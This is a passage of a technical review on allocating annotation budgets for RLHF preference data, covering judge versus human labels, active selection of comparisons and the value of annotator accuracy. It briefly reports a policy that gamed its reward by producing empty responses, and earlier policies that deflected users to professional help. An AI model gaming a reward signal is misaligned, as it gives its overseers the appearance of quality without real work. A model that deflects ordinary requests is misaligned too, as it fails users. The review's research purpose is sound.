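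Most of the benefit depended on people. In the first round, filtering new pairs with judges alone raised the average score on reward model tests by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with judging without them.

However, annotators needed good tools to make much difference. They raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, language models and written guidance for each pair.

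Trained policies also provide some evidence. Liu and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B, which then averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks that rely on AI judges. When trained with their older 27-billion-parameter reward model, it averaged 34.4. The reward models differ in more than data curation, so curation may not account for the whole gap.

### How many pairs did people label?

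The Skywork paper says only that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The team's weekly output over nine months adds up to 78,000 to 117,000, so the true number is probably near 100,000, or about 0.4% of the 26 million pairs kept. At the researchers' estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

Liu and colleagues also suggest how to divide a budget of $50,000. Half would buy 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each. The other half would buy 500,000 judge labels at $0.05 and automatic filtering for several million pairs at $0.01. However, the judge labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for the filtering. A plan that stays within the budget would be:

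- 50,000 human labels, for $25,000
- 200,000 judge labels, for $10,000
- automatic filtering of 1.5 million pairs, for $15,000

They did not compare different ways of dividing the money, so there is no evidence that half is the best share for people. They suggest stopping purchases of filtered data when another million pairs would add less than a set amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average test score. A million pairs cost $10,000 at a cent each.

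### Why plain mixing does worse

Xu and colleagues tested something close to plain mixing. They kept the targeted human labels but did not repeat them or remove the judge's doubtful labels from the training data. After five rounds, accuracy on the chat data had risen only from 75.0% to 75.8%, because the judge's remaining errors outnumbered the corrections. The full method reached 87.7% with the same number of human labels.

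The choice of cases matters because, if a judge is right 75% of the time and people label pairs at random, three-quarters of their work goes to labels that were already right. But perfect targeting can't explain the whole gain. Correcting 6% of the labels would raise accuracy from about 75% to 81%, while RLTHF reached nearly 90%. The rest must come from retraining on cleaner data, which lets the reward model apply what it learned from the corrections to pairs that nobody checked.

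The order of training probably matters too. Mallen and Belrose's method trains on the correct labels last, so they can override what the model learned from the weak ones. In a single mixed run, both kinds of label influence the model until the end. Mallen and Belrose did not test a mixed run, so their results don't show how much the order contributes.

The mixtures that failed for Banerjee and colleagues combined human and synthetic pairs in one run, and the two sources also differed in who wrote the responses. Describing such a mixture by its split in dollars is misleading, because even if 90% of the money went to people, it would contain about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. HyPER and RLTHF avoid the resulting difference in style by having people and the judge label the same pool of responses.

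Human labels can also be more useful for checking the judge than as training examples. In a mixed dataset, each label is one example among many. In Skywork's first stage, a human-checked pair could reveal a weakness in the reward model, be used to find similar pairs, and guide the judges in labelling them. Mistakes in the human-checked set are therefore more harmful, because they can spread to the labels of similar pairs. This is a good reason to give the people who label that set more time and better tools.

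### Demonstrations compete for the same people

Annotators who can compare two responses can often also write demonstrations, which are prompts paired with ideal responses for use in supervised fine-tuning. Developers have to divide annotators' time between the two tasks.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested this division in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They varied the budget from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share of demonstrations from none to all. They measured summaries and helpfulness by win rates, with GPT-4o as the judge, and grade-school maths and instruction following by accuracy.

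With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With larger budgets, spending most of the money on preferences worked better. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations entirely hurt results, especially in maths. The untrained model often answered in a word or two, even when prompted for step-by-step working. Direct preference optimization penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so it had trouble teaching a format that the model rarely used. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference training solved this and improved results on analytical tests by 15% to 20%. A developer who starts with a model that already follows instructions has less need for demonstrations, because the company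 that released it has already paid for that step.

These figures are based on every example costing the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated maths data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference $0.0011. For human annotators, they cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and use Lee and colleagues' $0.67 for a preference. The gap between the two is likely to be wider with experts. If a scientist paid $90 an hour takes an hour to write a response and 15 minutes to compare two, a demonstration costs $90, four times as much as a preference. At most of the price ratios Raghavendra and colleagues tried, the best plan was still to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the rest on preferences.

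The exact split may not matter much. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 14 billion parameters to find every split of an annotation budget between demonstrations and preferences that came close to the best result. If a developer accepts 90% of the best score, the acceptable splits cover 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The acceptable range was generally wider for larger models, and wider still when demonstrations cost more than preferences.

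That standard is fairly loose, though. If the best split gives 80% accuracy in maths, a split that gives 72% counts as acceptable, and few developers would give up 8 percentage points. For summaries, the study measured how many words a summary shared with a reference text, which is a poor guide to what people prefer.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing five splits on a small model, from no demonstrations to all demonstrations, and using the middle of the acceptable range for the large one. In their own data, the split chosen this way scored within 5% of the large model's best score 94% of the time. At their highest estimate of $0.0003 per example, the computing for five runs with 10,000 examples each would cost $15.

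The test requires more data than the final run. To compare all five splits at a budget of 10,000 examples, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preferences, twice what the budget allows, so buying both sets from people would defeat the purpose. At the GPT-4o prices that Raghavendra and colleagues paid, synthetic versions would cost about $34. A developer could use those to find a reasonable split before ordering the human data, as long as the best split is similar for synthetic and human examples. Neither study tested that, since each task used either human or synthetic data throughout.

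## How much can be saved by choosing which comparisons people label?

A developer usually has far more comparisons than it can afford to have people label, and choosing among them at random wastes some of the money. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. An annotator's choice between the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." teaches the reward model almost nothing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which answer is right. Paying for a label is also wasteful when the reward model already predicts the result correctly.

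Active learning means choosing to label the comparisons expected to be most informative. Estimates of the share of labels this saves range from none to more than nine in ten. But the researchers who measured the saving used simulated choices, verdicts from judges or reward models, or human labels from existing datasets, and none hired annotators.

### Three rules and three pairs

Consider the wine-stained wool carpet again. Suppose a developer has trained four reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. Such a group is called an ensemble. Each model predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer the first response in three candidate pairs (the numbers are invented):

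- Reworded pair: blotting with cold water and vinegar, against the same advice in other words. All four models predict 50%.
- Bleach pair: vinegar against bleach. Two models predict 97% and two predict 93%.
- Baking soda pair: vinegar against a baking soda paste. Two models predict 90% and two predict 30%.

| Pair | Average prediction p | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Disagreement (variance) | Expected information gain |
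|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Bleach | 95% | 0.048 | 0.0004 | 0.006 bits |
| Baking soda | 60% | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.30 bits |

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose result is hardest to predict. Here it picks the reworded pair, which is a mistake because both results are equally likely and will remain so even after a thousand labels.

A rule based on disagreement picks the baking soda pair, where at least two of the four models must be wrong. Expected information gain picks the same pair. It equals the entropy (unpredictability) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the four separate predictions. The subtraction removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the developer knew which model was right.

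Suppose the developer starts by giving equal weight to the two models that favour vinegar and the two that don't. By Bayes' rule, the combined weight on the first two rises from 50% to 75% if the annotator picks vinegar and falls to 12.5% if she picks baking soda. A label on the reworded pair would leave that weight at 50% either way.

A label only reveals the difference between two responses, so comparing two uncertain responses may not help identify the best one. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this with one good response and two equally bad ones. They criticise an optimistic selection method, which favours responses that might turn out to be very good. If it compares the two bad responses first, the label doesn't show how either compares with the good one. Both still look promising, so the method compares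 them again. Li and Yan prove that this has at least a 16% chance of continuing for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy gets weaker. With a weak penalty, it could last for more than 10,000 comparisons. They propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy instead.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

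The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained Gemma 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, maths and other tasks, with one comparison per prompt. They tested four methods:

- Offline: the starting policy writes all the responses. Once all the choices are in, the researchers train a reward model and then the policy.
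- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, the researchers train a new reward model and policy on all the choices so far. The new policy writes the next responses.
- Online: the reward model and policy both update after every 64 choices. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the method picks two at random for comparison.
- Information-directed exploration: this works like the online method, but an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model picks the pair on which its predictions vary most.

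Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. At $1.30 per label, that would cut the cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000.

This experiment simulated human choices with a reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than Gemma 9B. It scored both responses, and the program then chose one at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same reward model was also used to calculate the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. As in the gold-reward experiments, this design leaves out systematic error. Real annotators may also disagree with one another in ways that a single model can't reproduce.

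### Updating the model or choosing the pairs?

The tenfold saving combines the gains from two changes. The first, from offline to online training, is updating the models as labels arrive. The second, from online training to information-directed exploration, is choosing which pairs people label. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both gains are enormous, but they give a multiple only for the two together. They put the savings in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

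Updating helps because the labels then cover responses that the current policy writes. In earlier online methods, however, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. In the new method, each response's training signal is its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to every signal, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse.

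Part of the online method's advantage may come from its choice of training pairs rather than from the labels. The offline policy trained on random pairs of its own responses, while the online policy also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, which gives a clearer signal. A developer with a fixed set of old labels could use such pairs too, without buying new labels.

The second step is a cleaner test of selection, because both methods update after every batch. The ensemble uses a slightly more complex scoring component, but the researchers found it didn't help the other methods. The gain from selection also depends on having a reward model. When the researchers updated the policy directly from the choices instead, the results were not competitive.

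### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels chosen by their method would be worth a billion offline labels. This 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where a and b differ between methods. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to n raised to the power (b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the new method and b₂ to the offline one. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the projected gain would be about 230.

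The thousandfold result also assumes that the offline curve continues in the same way from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. Both curves approach a win rate of 100%, which may be impossible when people disagree about which response is better. The tenfold result is therefore much better evidence than the thousandfold one.

### Choosing pairs with a large difference in quality

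When training a policy directly on labelled pairs, the best pair to label may be one like vinegar against bleach, which the other rules would skip. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues had 30 models answer each of about 61,000 prompts. An ensemble estimated the quality of each response, a selection rule picked two responses per prompt, and the judge Qwen3-235B labelled them. The researchers then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy and, separately, a reward model.

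A new rule, DRTS, draws a random plausible score for each response from the ensemble's range of estimates and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. This usually pairs a good response with a bad one, but uncertain responses are still sometimes chosen. With direct preference optimization, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, a reduction of at least five-sixths in the number of pairs.

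The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The policy columns average the gains on four tests, which measure maths, instruction following, truthfulness and win rate as decided by a judge. SimPO is another method of training directly on pairs. The reward model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2.

| Selection rule | Policy, direct preference optimization | Policy, SimPO | Reward model |
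|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| Most disagreement (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that both look good (DTS) | 2.3 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| One good and one bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B, no labels | 13.7 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

InfoMax is close to the rule that worked well for Asghari and colleagues, yet here it trained a worse policy than random selection. A pair that is useful for training a reward model can be a poor example for training a policy directly. InfoMax often picked responses from small, erratic models, so even the preferred response averaged only 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 under random selection. Direct preference optimization then trained the policy to favour those mediocre responses. In the Google experiment, the labels trained a reward model, which could then pick much better responses for the policy to train on.

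The method in the last row of the table uses no labels and simply treats the answer from Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from its 0.6-billion-parameter model. With direct preference optimization, this did slightly better than DRTS, so a developer using that training method on common tasks should try it before paying for any labels. The method did much worse for training a reward model, probably because every pair came from the same two models.

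DRTS's advantage also shrinks outside direct preference optimization. With SimPO, it beat random selection by 1.5 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. For reward models, DRTS needed 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset, only about a third fewer than the full dataset contains. Its average gain over five repeat runs was 27.7 points, almost the same as the single result for random selection, although those runs may have used settings tuned for training policies.

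### Why near-ties can be worth labelling

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend the opposite kind of pair for training a reward model. Their aim is to predict the preferred response in every pair correctly. Suppose the score difference between two responses lies somewhere from 0.5 to 4.5. The range is wide, but the first response is better throughout it, so another label is unnecessary. A range from −0.5 to 1 is narrower, but it leaves the winner in doubt. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

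half the width of the range − |estimated score difference|

The first pair scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the second 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the rule picks the second. The reworded carpet pair shows why the width matters too. Once the reward model has learned that both responses are equally good, the range around zero is very narrow, so the rule picks a different pair.

Zhao and Jun calculate the saving for a simple case with d separate things to learn, where every preference is clear except one, which has a small score difference ε. A rule based only on the width of the range spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² labels. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is close to the best possible case for their rule, and real datasets contain many near-ties.

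They also present a more elaborate method with a general guarantee that limits the number of labels needed to get every preference right with high probability. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow a fixed formula based on features the developer can already measure. The method also roughly doubles the labeling cost, because it requires new labels for all the selected comparisons at the end. For the statistics to be valid, the choice of pairs can't depend on the labels used for the final estimate.

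On Anthropic's human labels, the simpler rule gave higher accuracy than random selection and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. The resulting reward models also tended to pick better responses out of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun trained only a small scoring component on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model and didn't train a policy, so their results don't show how much the extra accuracy would improve a policy.

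Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also favour close comparisons. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items with similar scores, as some chess tournaments do with players. After each round, it chooses pairs that make p(1 − p) as large as possible. In a simulation that ranked 100 items, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. But the simulation contained no language model and learned a separate score for each item. A reward model can apply what it learns from one response to others, so labelling random pairs should be less wasteful in practice.

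| Study | Baseline | Saving | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline training | Under 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs, direct preference optimization | 5,000–10,000 instead of 60,000 | Qwen3-235B as judge |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Random pairs, Bradley-Terry model | Under 2,500 instead of over 17,500 | Simulated choices |
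| Zhao and Jun | Random pairs and four other rules | Higher accuracy from the same number | Existing human labels |

### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active learning. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, collecting new labels from a judge or reward model as the policy changed. Their active method first picked the prompts for which the policy's output was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in quality.

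In the harmlessness tests with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs produced better results than selected pairs for all three models. Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% over its starting point with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. When a strong reward model supplied the labels, the two methods differed by at most 5 points for every model.

The choice of candidates probably explains why large gaps helped so much in ActiveUltraFeedback but not in Oh and colleagues' study. Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models of very different quality. When they kept only the 15 largest, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. Oh and colleagues took all their candidates from a single policy, whose responses to a prompt are likely to be much more alike. They suggest that a random sample of the policy's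 own responses is informative enough for a model that needs little new knowledge.

Active selection did help in the experiments when the reward model was weak. With an older reward model, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on standard benchmarks by 12 points, while active selection lowered it by only 0.4. The score under random selection varied greatly between the three runs, so the average probably reflects a collapse in one or two of them. In one extreme case of overoptimization, a Gemma policy ended up writing only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. A developer could prevent such collapses more directly by using a better reward model.

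These results don't rule out other methods. Oh and colleagues tested one selection rule, on small models, and did not use an ensemble. But a poor rule can be worse than random selection. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, uncertainty sampling did far worse because it used most of its labels on a group of near-ties that all provided the same information.

Labels for reasoning tasks seem to differ more in value. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a reward model that checks each step of a solution learned more from 256,000 selected examples than from the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems using the model's own most common answer as the label, and obtained correct answers for only some problems. When they chose those problems at random,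 training still collapsed because the remaining wrong labels reinforced themselves. Choosing the problems where a correction would change the training signal most gave much better results. That rule requires knowing the answers in advance, so they trained a small classifier to predict which corrections would matter. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, this method came much closer to the results of training with correct answers for all of them.

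### What selection costs

Active learning requires generating more responses than people label. Asghari and colleagues generated 16 for each comparison, or 320,000 for 20,000 labels. At 2026 prices for a model about the size of theirs, these would cost roughly $25. Generating 30 per comparison with models of up to 671 billion parameters costs far more.

Annotators may also have to wait while the models update between batches. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take 313 batches. The Skywork team's output of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week would fill one batch in about an hour. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. A three-minute wait each hour would waste about 5% of the annotators' paid time, but the developer could avoid it by preparing the next batch while people label the current one. Keeping annotators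 available throughout training is harder, whereas with offline collection a vendor can label everything as a single order.

Selected pairs may also take longer to judge. Comparing two bad answers to a riddle might take seconds, but comparing two plausible legal arguments that differ on one point could take half an hour. If the selected comparisons take twice as long, the developer has to cut the number of labels by more than half to save anything on pay.

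Data chosen for one model may not suit another. ActiveUltraFeedback gives some reassurance, since it used one model to select the pairs and trained a different one on them. But the training method made a big difference. With IPO, training on the pairs chosen by InfoMax reduced the policy's maths score from 76% to almost zero. Selected labels also can't replace the random sample that an evaluation needs.

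The members of an ensemble usually share most of one model, so they can also share its systematic errors. The selection rule will then skip the comparisons that could correct those errors. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) still describe measuring uncertainty in large reward models as a key challenge. They tested their solution on simulated control tasks, not on language.

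### The label price at which selection pays

Selection pays when the price of a label is higher than the extra cost of selection divided by the number of labels it saves. ActiveUltraFeedback's computing records make it possible to estimate that price. Generating 30 responses to each of the 61,000 prompts took about 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection took 32. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this comes to 3.1 cents per selected pair. A random pair needs only two responses, which cost about 0.2 cents. If random selection needs r labels and active selection needs s, then

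break-even price = (setup cost + $0.031 × s − $0.002 × r) / (r − s)

The last column assumes that an engineer's work to set up and test the system costs $15,000.

| Labels needed at random | Labels needed with selection | Break-even price, computing only | Break-even price with setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20,000 | $0.001 | $0.08 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | $0.004 | $0.30 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | $0.03 | $3.03 |
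| 10,000 | 9,000 | $0.26 | $15.26 |

For crowdworker labels at $1.30 each, the computing is cheap enough in all four cases, but only the two large orders save enough to cover the setup. The developer has to save about 11,500 labels to recover the $15,000 setup cost. With a lawyer's comparisons at $150 each, saving 100 is enough. For synthetic labels at a cent each, choosing comparisons is rarely worth the work unless the developer already has the system and expects to save most of the labels.

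The saving from selection is the least certain number in this calculation, and if there is none, selection isn't worthwhile at any label price. A developer can get a rough estimate before hiring labelers by having a judge model label 10,000 selected pairs and 10,000 random ones, then training a small policy on different amounts of each. At a cent per label, the labels would cost $200, and generating and selecting the pairs would cost about $330. The estimate would be more reliable for a large saving than for a small one, because people will disagree with the judge on some pairs.

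## When do better annotators beat more annotations?

Paying more for each label makes sense if the added accuracy improves the model more than spending the same money on extra labels would. When errors are random, a short calculation gives an upper limit on what accuracy is worth. That limit doesn't apply when errors are systematic, because extra labels with the same bias don't correct it. Most of the evidence measures how often labels are right or how often annotators agree, and few studies train a policy on the labels.

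### What accuracy is worth

Suppose a developer is comparing two reward models, and the first is right on 4 more pairs in every 100. Perfect labels would show a lead of 4 points. If each label is right with probability q, some labels count against the first model on pairs it got right, and the lead shrinks to (2q − 1) × 4 points. That is 1.6 points with labels that are 70% accurate and 2.4 points at 80%.

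Small leads are harder to tell from chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, so the value of one label is roughly proportional to

(2q − 1)²

This is 0.16 at 70% accuracy and 0.36 at 80%. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is therefore worth having 2.25 times as many labels, and a developer should pay at most 2.25 times as much per label for it. (Measured in bits of information, the ratio is 2.34.)

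Training a reward model means choosing among a huge number of candidates instead of two, but accuracy matters in the same way. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a proof for labels that flip at random. If one of H candidate rules is exactly right, a learner can pick the rule that disagrees least with the labels. With probability 1 − δ, its error will be below ε if it has at least this many labels:

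2 ln(2H/δ) / [ε²(2q − 1)²]

With 1,000 candidates and both ε and δ at 5%, about 53,000 labels are enough at 70% accuracy, 23,500 at 80% and 8,500 at 100%. Fewer may be enough, but *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that, for one simple kind of classifier, the number of labels needed depends on their accuracy whatever method is used.

| Label accuracy | (2q − 1)² | Value compared with a 70% label | Most worth paying if a 70% label costs $1.30 |
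|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.25 | $0.33 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1 | $1.30 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 2.25 | $2.93 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 4 | $5.20 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.1 | $6.58 |
| 100% | 1 | 6.25 | $8.13 |

Even a perfect annotator is worth only about six who are right 70% of the time and err at random. If a lawyer is right 95% of the time, paying $150 per comparison makes sense only when crowdworkers are right less than about 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. For a scientist who costs the developer $34 per comparison, the threshold is about 59%. Crowdworkers may well be that inaccurate on contract law or organic chemistry, but probably not on everyday questions.

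Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how random label errors affect the trained policy. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of summaries and chat responses, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained a 770-million-parameter policy on those labels. They also used the gold model to measure the policy's win rate against the starting policy. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy with 45% of the labels wrong, and made it worse only at 50%.

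This curve makes sense if the researchers had more labels than they needed. They labelled four pairs for every prompt, so random errors could average out until accuracy got close to chance. A developer with many labels that are 80% accurate would probably gain little from raising accuracy to 90%, while one with a small budget or a very confusing task would gain a lot. The models were small even for 2024, and the labels contained no systematic error.

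### Working out accuracy from agreement

A developer seldom knows q, because knowing it would require the right answers. Agreement between annotators can give an estimate. If two people are each right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The value of a label, (2q − 1)², equals 2 × agreement − 1, so the agreement rate determines it. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons in 2022, which gives a value of 0.26 and an accuracy, q, of about 75%.

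The student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, which by the same formula implies accuracies of 82% and 92%. According to *DMoERM* (2024), agreement in human preference data is usually between 60% and 75%. One label from annotators who agree 75% of the time is worth two and a half labels from annotators who agree 60% of the time.

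The estimate for Anthropic assumes that researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers were right only 66% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time, and each of their labels was worth about a quarter of the original estimate.

All of this also assumes that each pair has one right answer. Suppose three-quarters of users like short replies and a quarter like detailed ones. Two annotators drawn from those users will agree 62.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate at Anthropic, even if neither makes a mistake. Better annotators would not raise that figure. Instructing everyone to prefer short replies might, but then the labels would no longer show that a quarter of users disagree.

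Ordinary reward models lose information about annotator disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed with pairs on which they agreed. Reward models gave similar differences in score to both, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A policy trained on those scores therefore gets about as much reward for a response that only one group of users prefers as for one that users agree is better.

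One way to tell taste from carelessness is to show an annotator the same pair again some days later. *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends this self-consistency check over the usual practice of comparing annotators with experts. An annotator who clicks at random will contradict herself, unlike one with a stable preference. But a stable misconception also produces consistent answers, so questions of fact still need an expert check.

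### One pair labelled three times, or three pairs once?

Many projects try to buy accuracy by having several people label each pair and taking the majority. With three annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

Combining three labels on the same pair by majority vote gives a label with a value of (2 × 0.784 − 1)², or 0.32. Three labels on separate pairs are worth 3 × 0.16, or 0.48, so taking a majority loses a third of the value. With five labels per pair, the loss is over 40%.

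Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, if a fixed budget of labels is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. Classifiers here are models that give yes-or-no answers, which includes reward models that pick the better response in a pair.

Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies the measured lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is label accuracy. This factor is 1.42 when labels are 70% accurate and never exceeds 1.5. Labeling three times as many items instead divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, which always helps more. This comparison is only suggestive, because it relies on bounds that could be looser for one plan than for the other. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a wrong result falls as the sample grows. Dorner and Hardt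 conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets, and a search of nearly five billion combinations of settings found no real exception.

The theorem applies to choosing the better model, not to measuring its exact accuracy, and it requires each label to be right more often than not. Repeated labels can also help if annotators' mistakes favour the worse model, for example because that model trained on part of the test set and learned the errors in it.

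For a budget, the theorem's most important assumption is that unlabelled items are nearly free. When labels are 70% accurate, the formula suggests that taking three per pair is worthwhile once preparing a pair costs about as much as one label. Model-written pairs cost a fraction of a cent, so the money is better spent labelling more of them. If a specialist spends an hour writing each question, repeated labels make sense. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for text and images, used three annotators per pair for its general questions and offered its experts $250 an hour. At that rate, three labels would cost $187.50 if each comparison took 15 minutes. Whether that would be wasteful depends on the cost of another good question.

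It is cheaper to buy two labels for each pair and add a third only if they disagree. If each label is 70% accurate, this takes 2.42 labels per pair on average and gives the same result as a majority of three. By the same formula, each label is worth 0.13, still less than the 0.16 it would be worth on a new pair. Dorner and Hardt leave plans of this kind as an open question.

The theory also supports single labels for training, but less firmly. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) finds that majority voting needs slightly more labels in total than single labeling. Dorner and Hardt review experiments with conflicting results. One from 2008 found that repeated labels helped some decision trees when the labels were very noisy, while one from 2021 found the opposite for fine-tuning language models. On this evidence, Tencent's three labels per pair were probably not the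 best use of its money, unless the company also used the disagreements. A few hundred pairs with two labels each are enough to estimate agreement, and Dorner and Hardt recommend starting a project with such a small sample.

### Removing careless annotators

Removing bad labels can help more than adding good ones. In the earlier case, a quarter of the labels are coin flips. Suppose they all come from careless annotators who click at random, while everyone else is right 80% of the time. Each label is then worth 0.20 on average. If the developer identifies these annotators and deletes their labels, the remaining three-quarters are worth 0.36 each, or 0.27 per label originally bought, which makes the smaller dataset a third more informative than the original.

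Identifying annotators who click through without reading takes some care. In 2022, Anthropic's team judged its crowdworkers by the quality of their conversations, expecting good writers to be good judges too. The 63% agreement suggests that this was a weak test. Judging annotators by the trained policy works even less well, because developers pool each annotator's labels with everyone else's, and often with synthetic data. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes assessing a person this way as nearly impossible.

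Early labels are often the worst. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a contract of about $500,000 that delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. If a developer discards the first two of six equal batches, each label it keeps costs 50% more than if it had kept them all. A long contract with the same people spreads that loss over more labels.

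### Instructions and the wording of the question

If the price of a comparison rises in proportion to the time spent on it, doubling the time is worth the money only if accuracy rises from 70% to at least 78%. Tripling the time has to raise accuracy from 70% to at least 85%. Better instructions cost less because a developer writes them only once.

DMoERM tested one such change on 200 pairs of creative texts. Three annotators compared half of the pairs directly. For the other half, they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall verdict. They agreed more on the overall verdict in the second half. *Multimodal RewardBench* also aimed to raise agreement, by instructing its experts to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. Higher agreement is a good sign only if the instructions direct annotators to the right qualities,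 because annotators would also agree more if they were told to pick the longer answer.

Asking annotators the wrong question can damage a whole dataset. In 2022, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke its model and pick the more harmful of two responses. The reward model could learn from their labels what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. Some of the resulting policies responded to any sign of displeasure by advising the user to seek professional help. The researchers decided to ask for the best response in future, which costs no more per label.

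*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training and wording can change how people choose. Subjects compared short routes in a computer game, where a delivery vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. A person can prefer the route that collects more points, or the route that shows better decisions, such as heading for the goal instead of a nearby coin. A learning algorithm has to assume one of these rules, and it will misread the choices of someone who follows the other.

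The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three ways:

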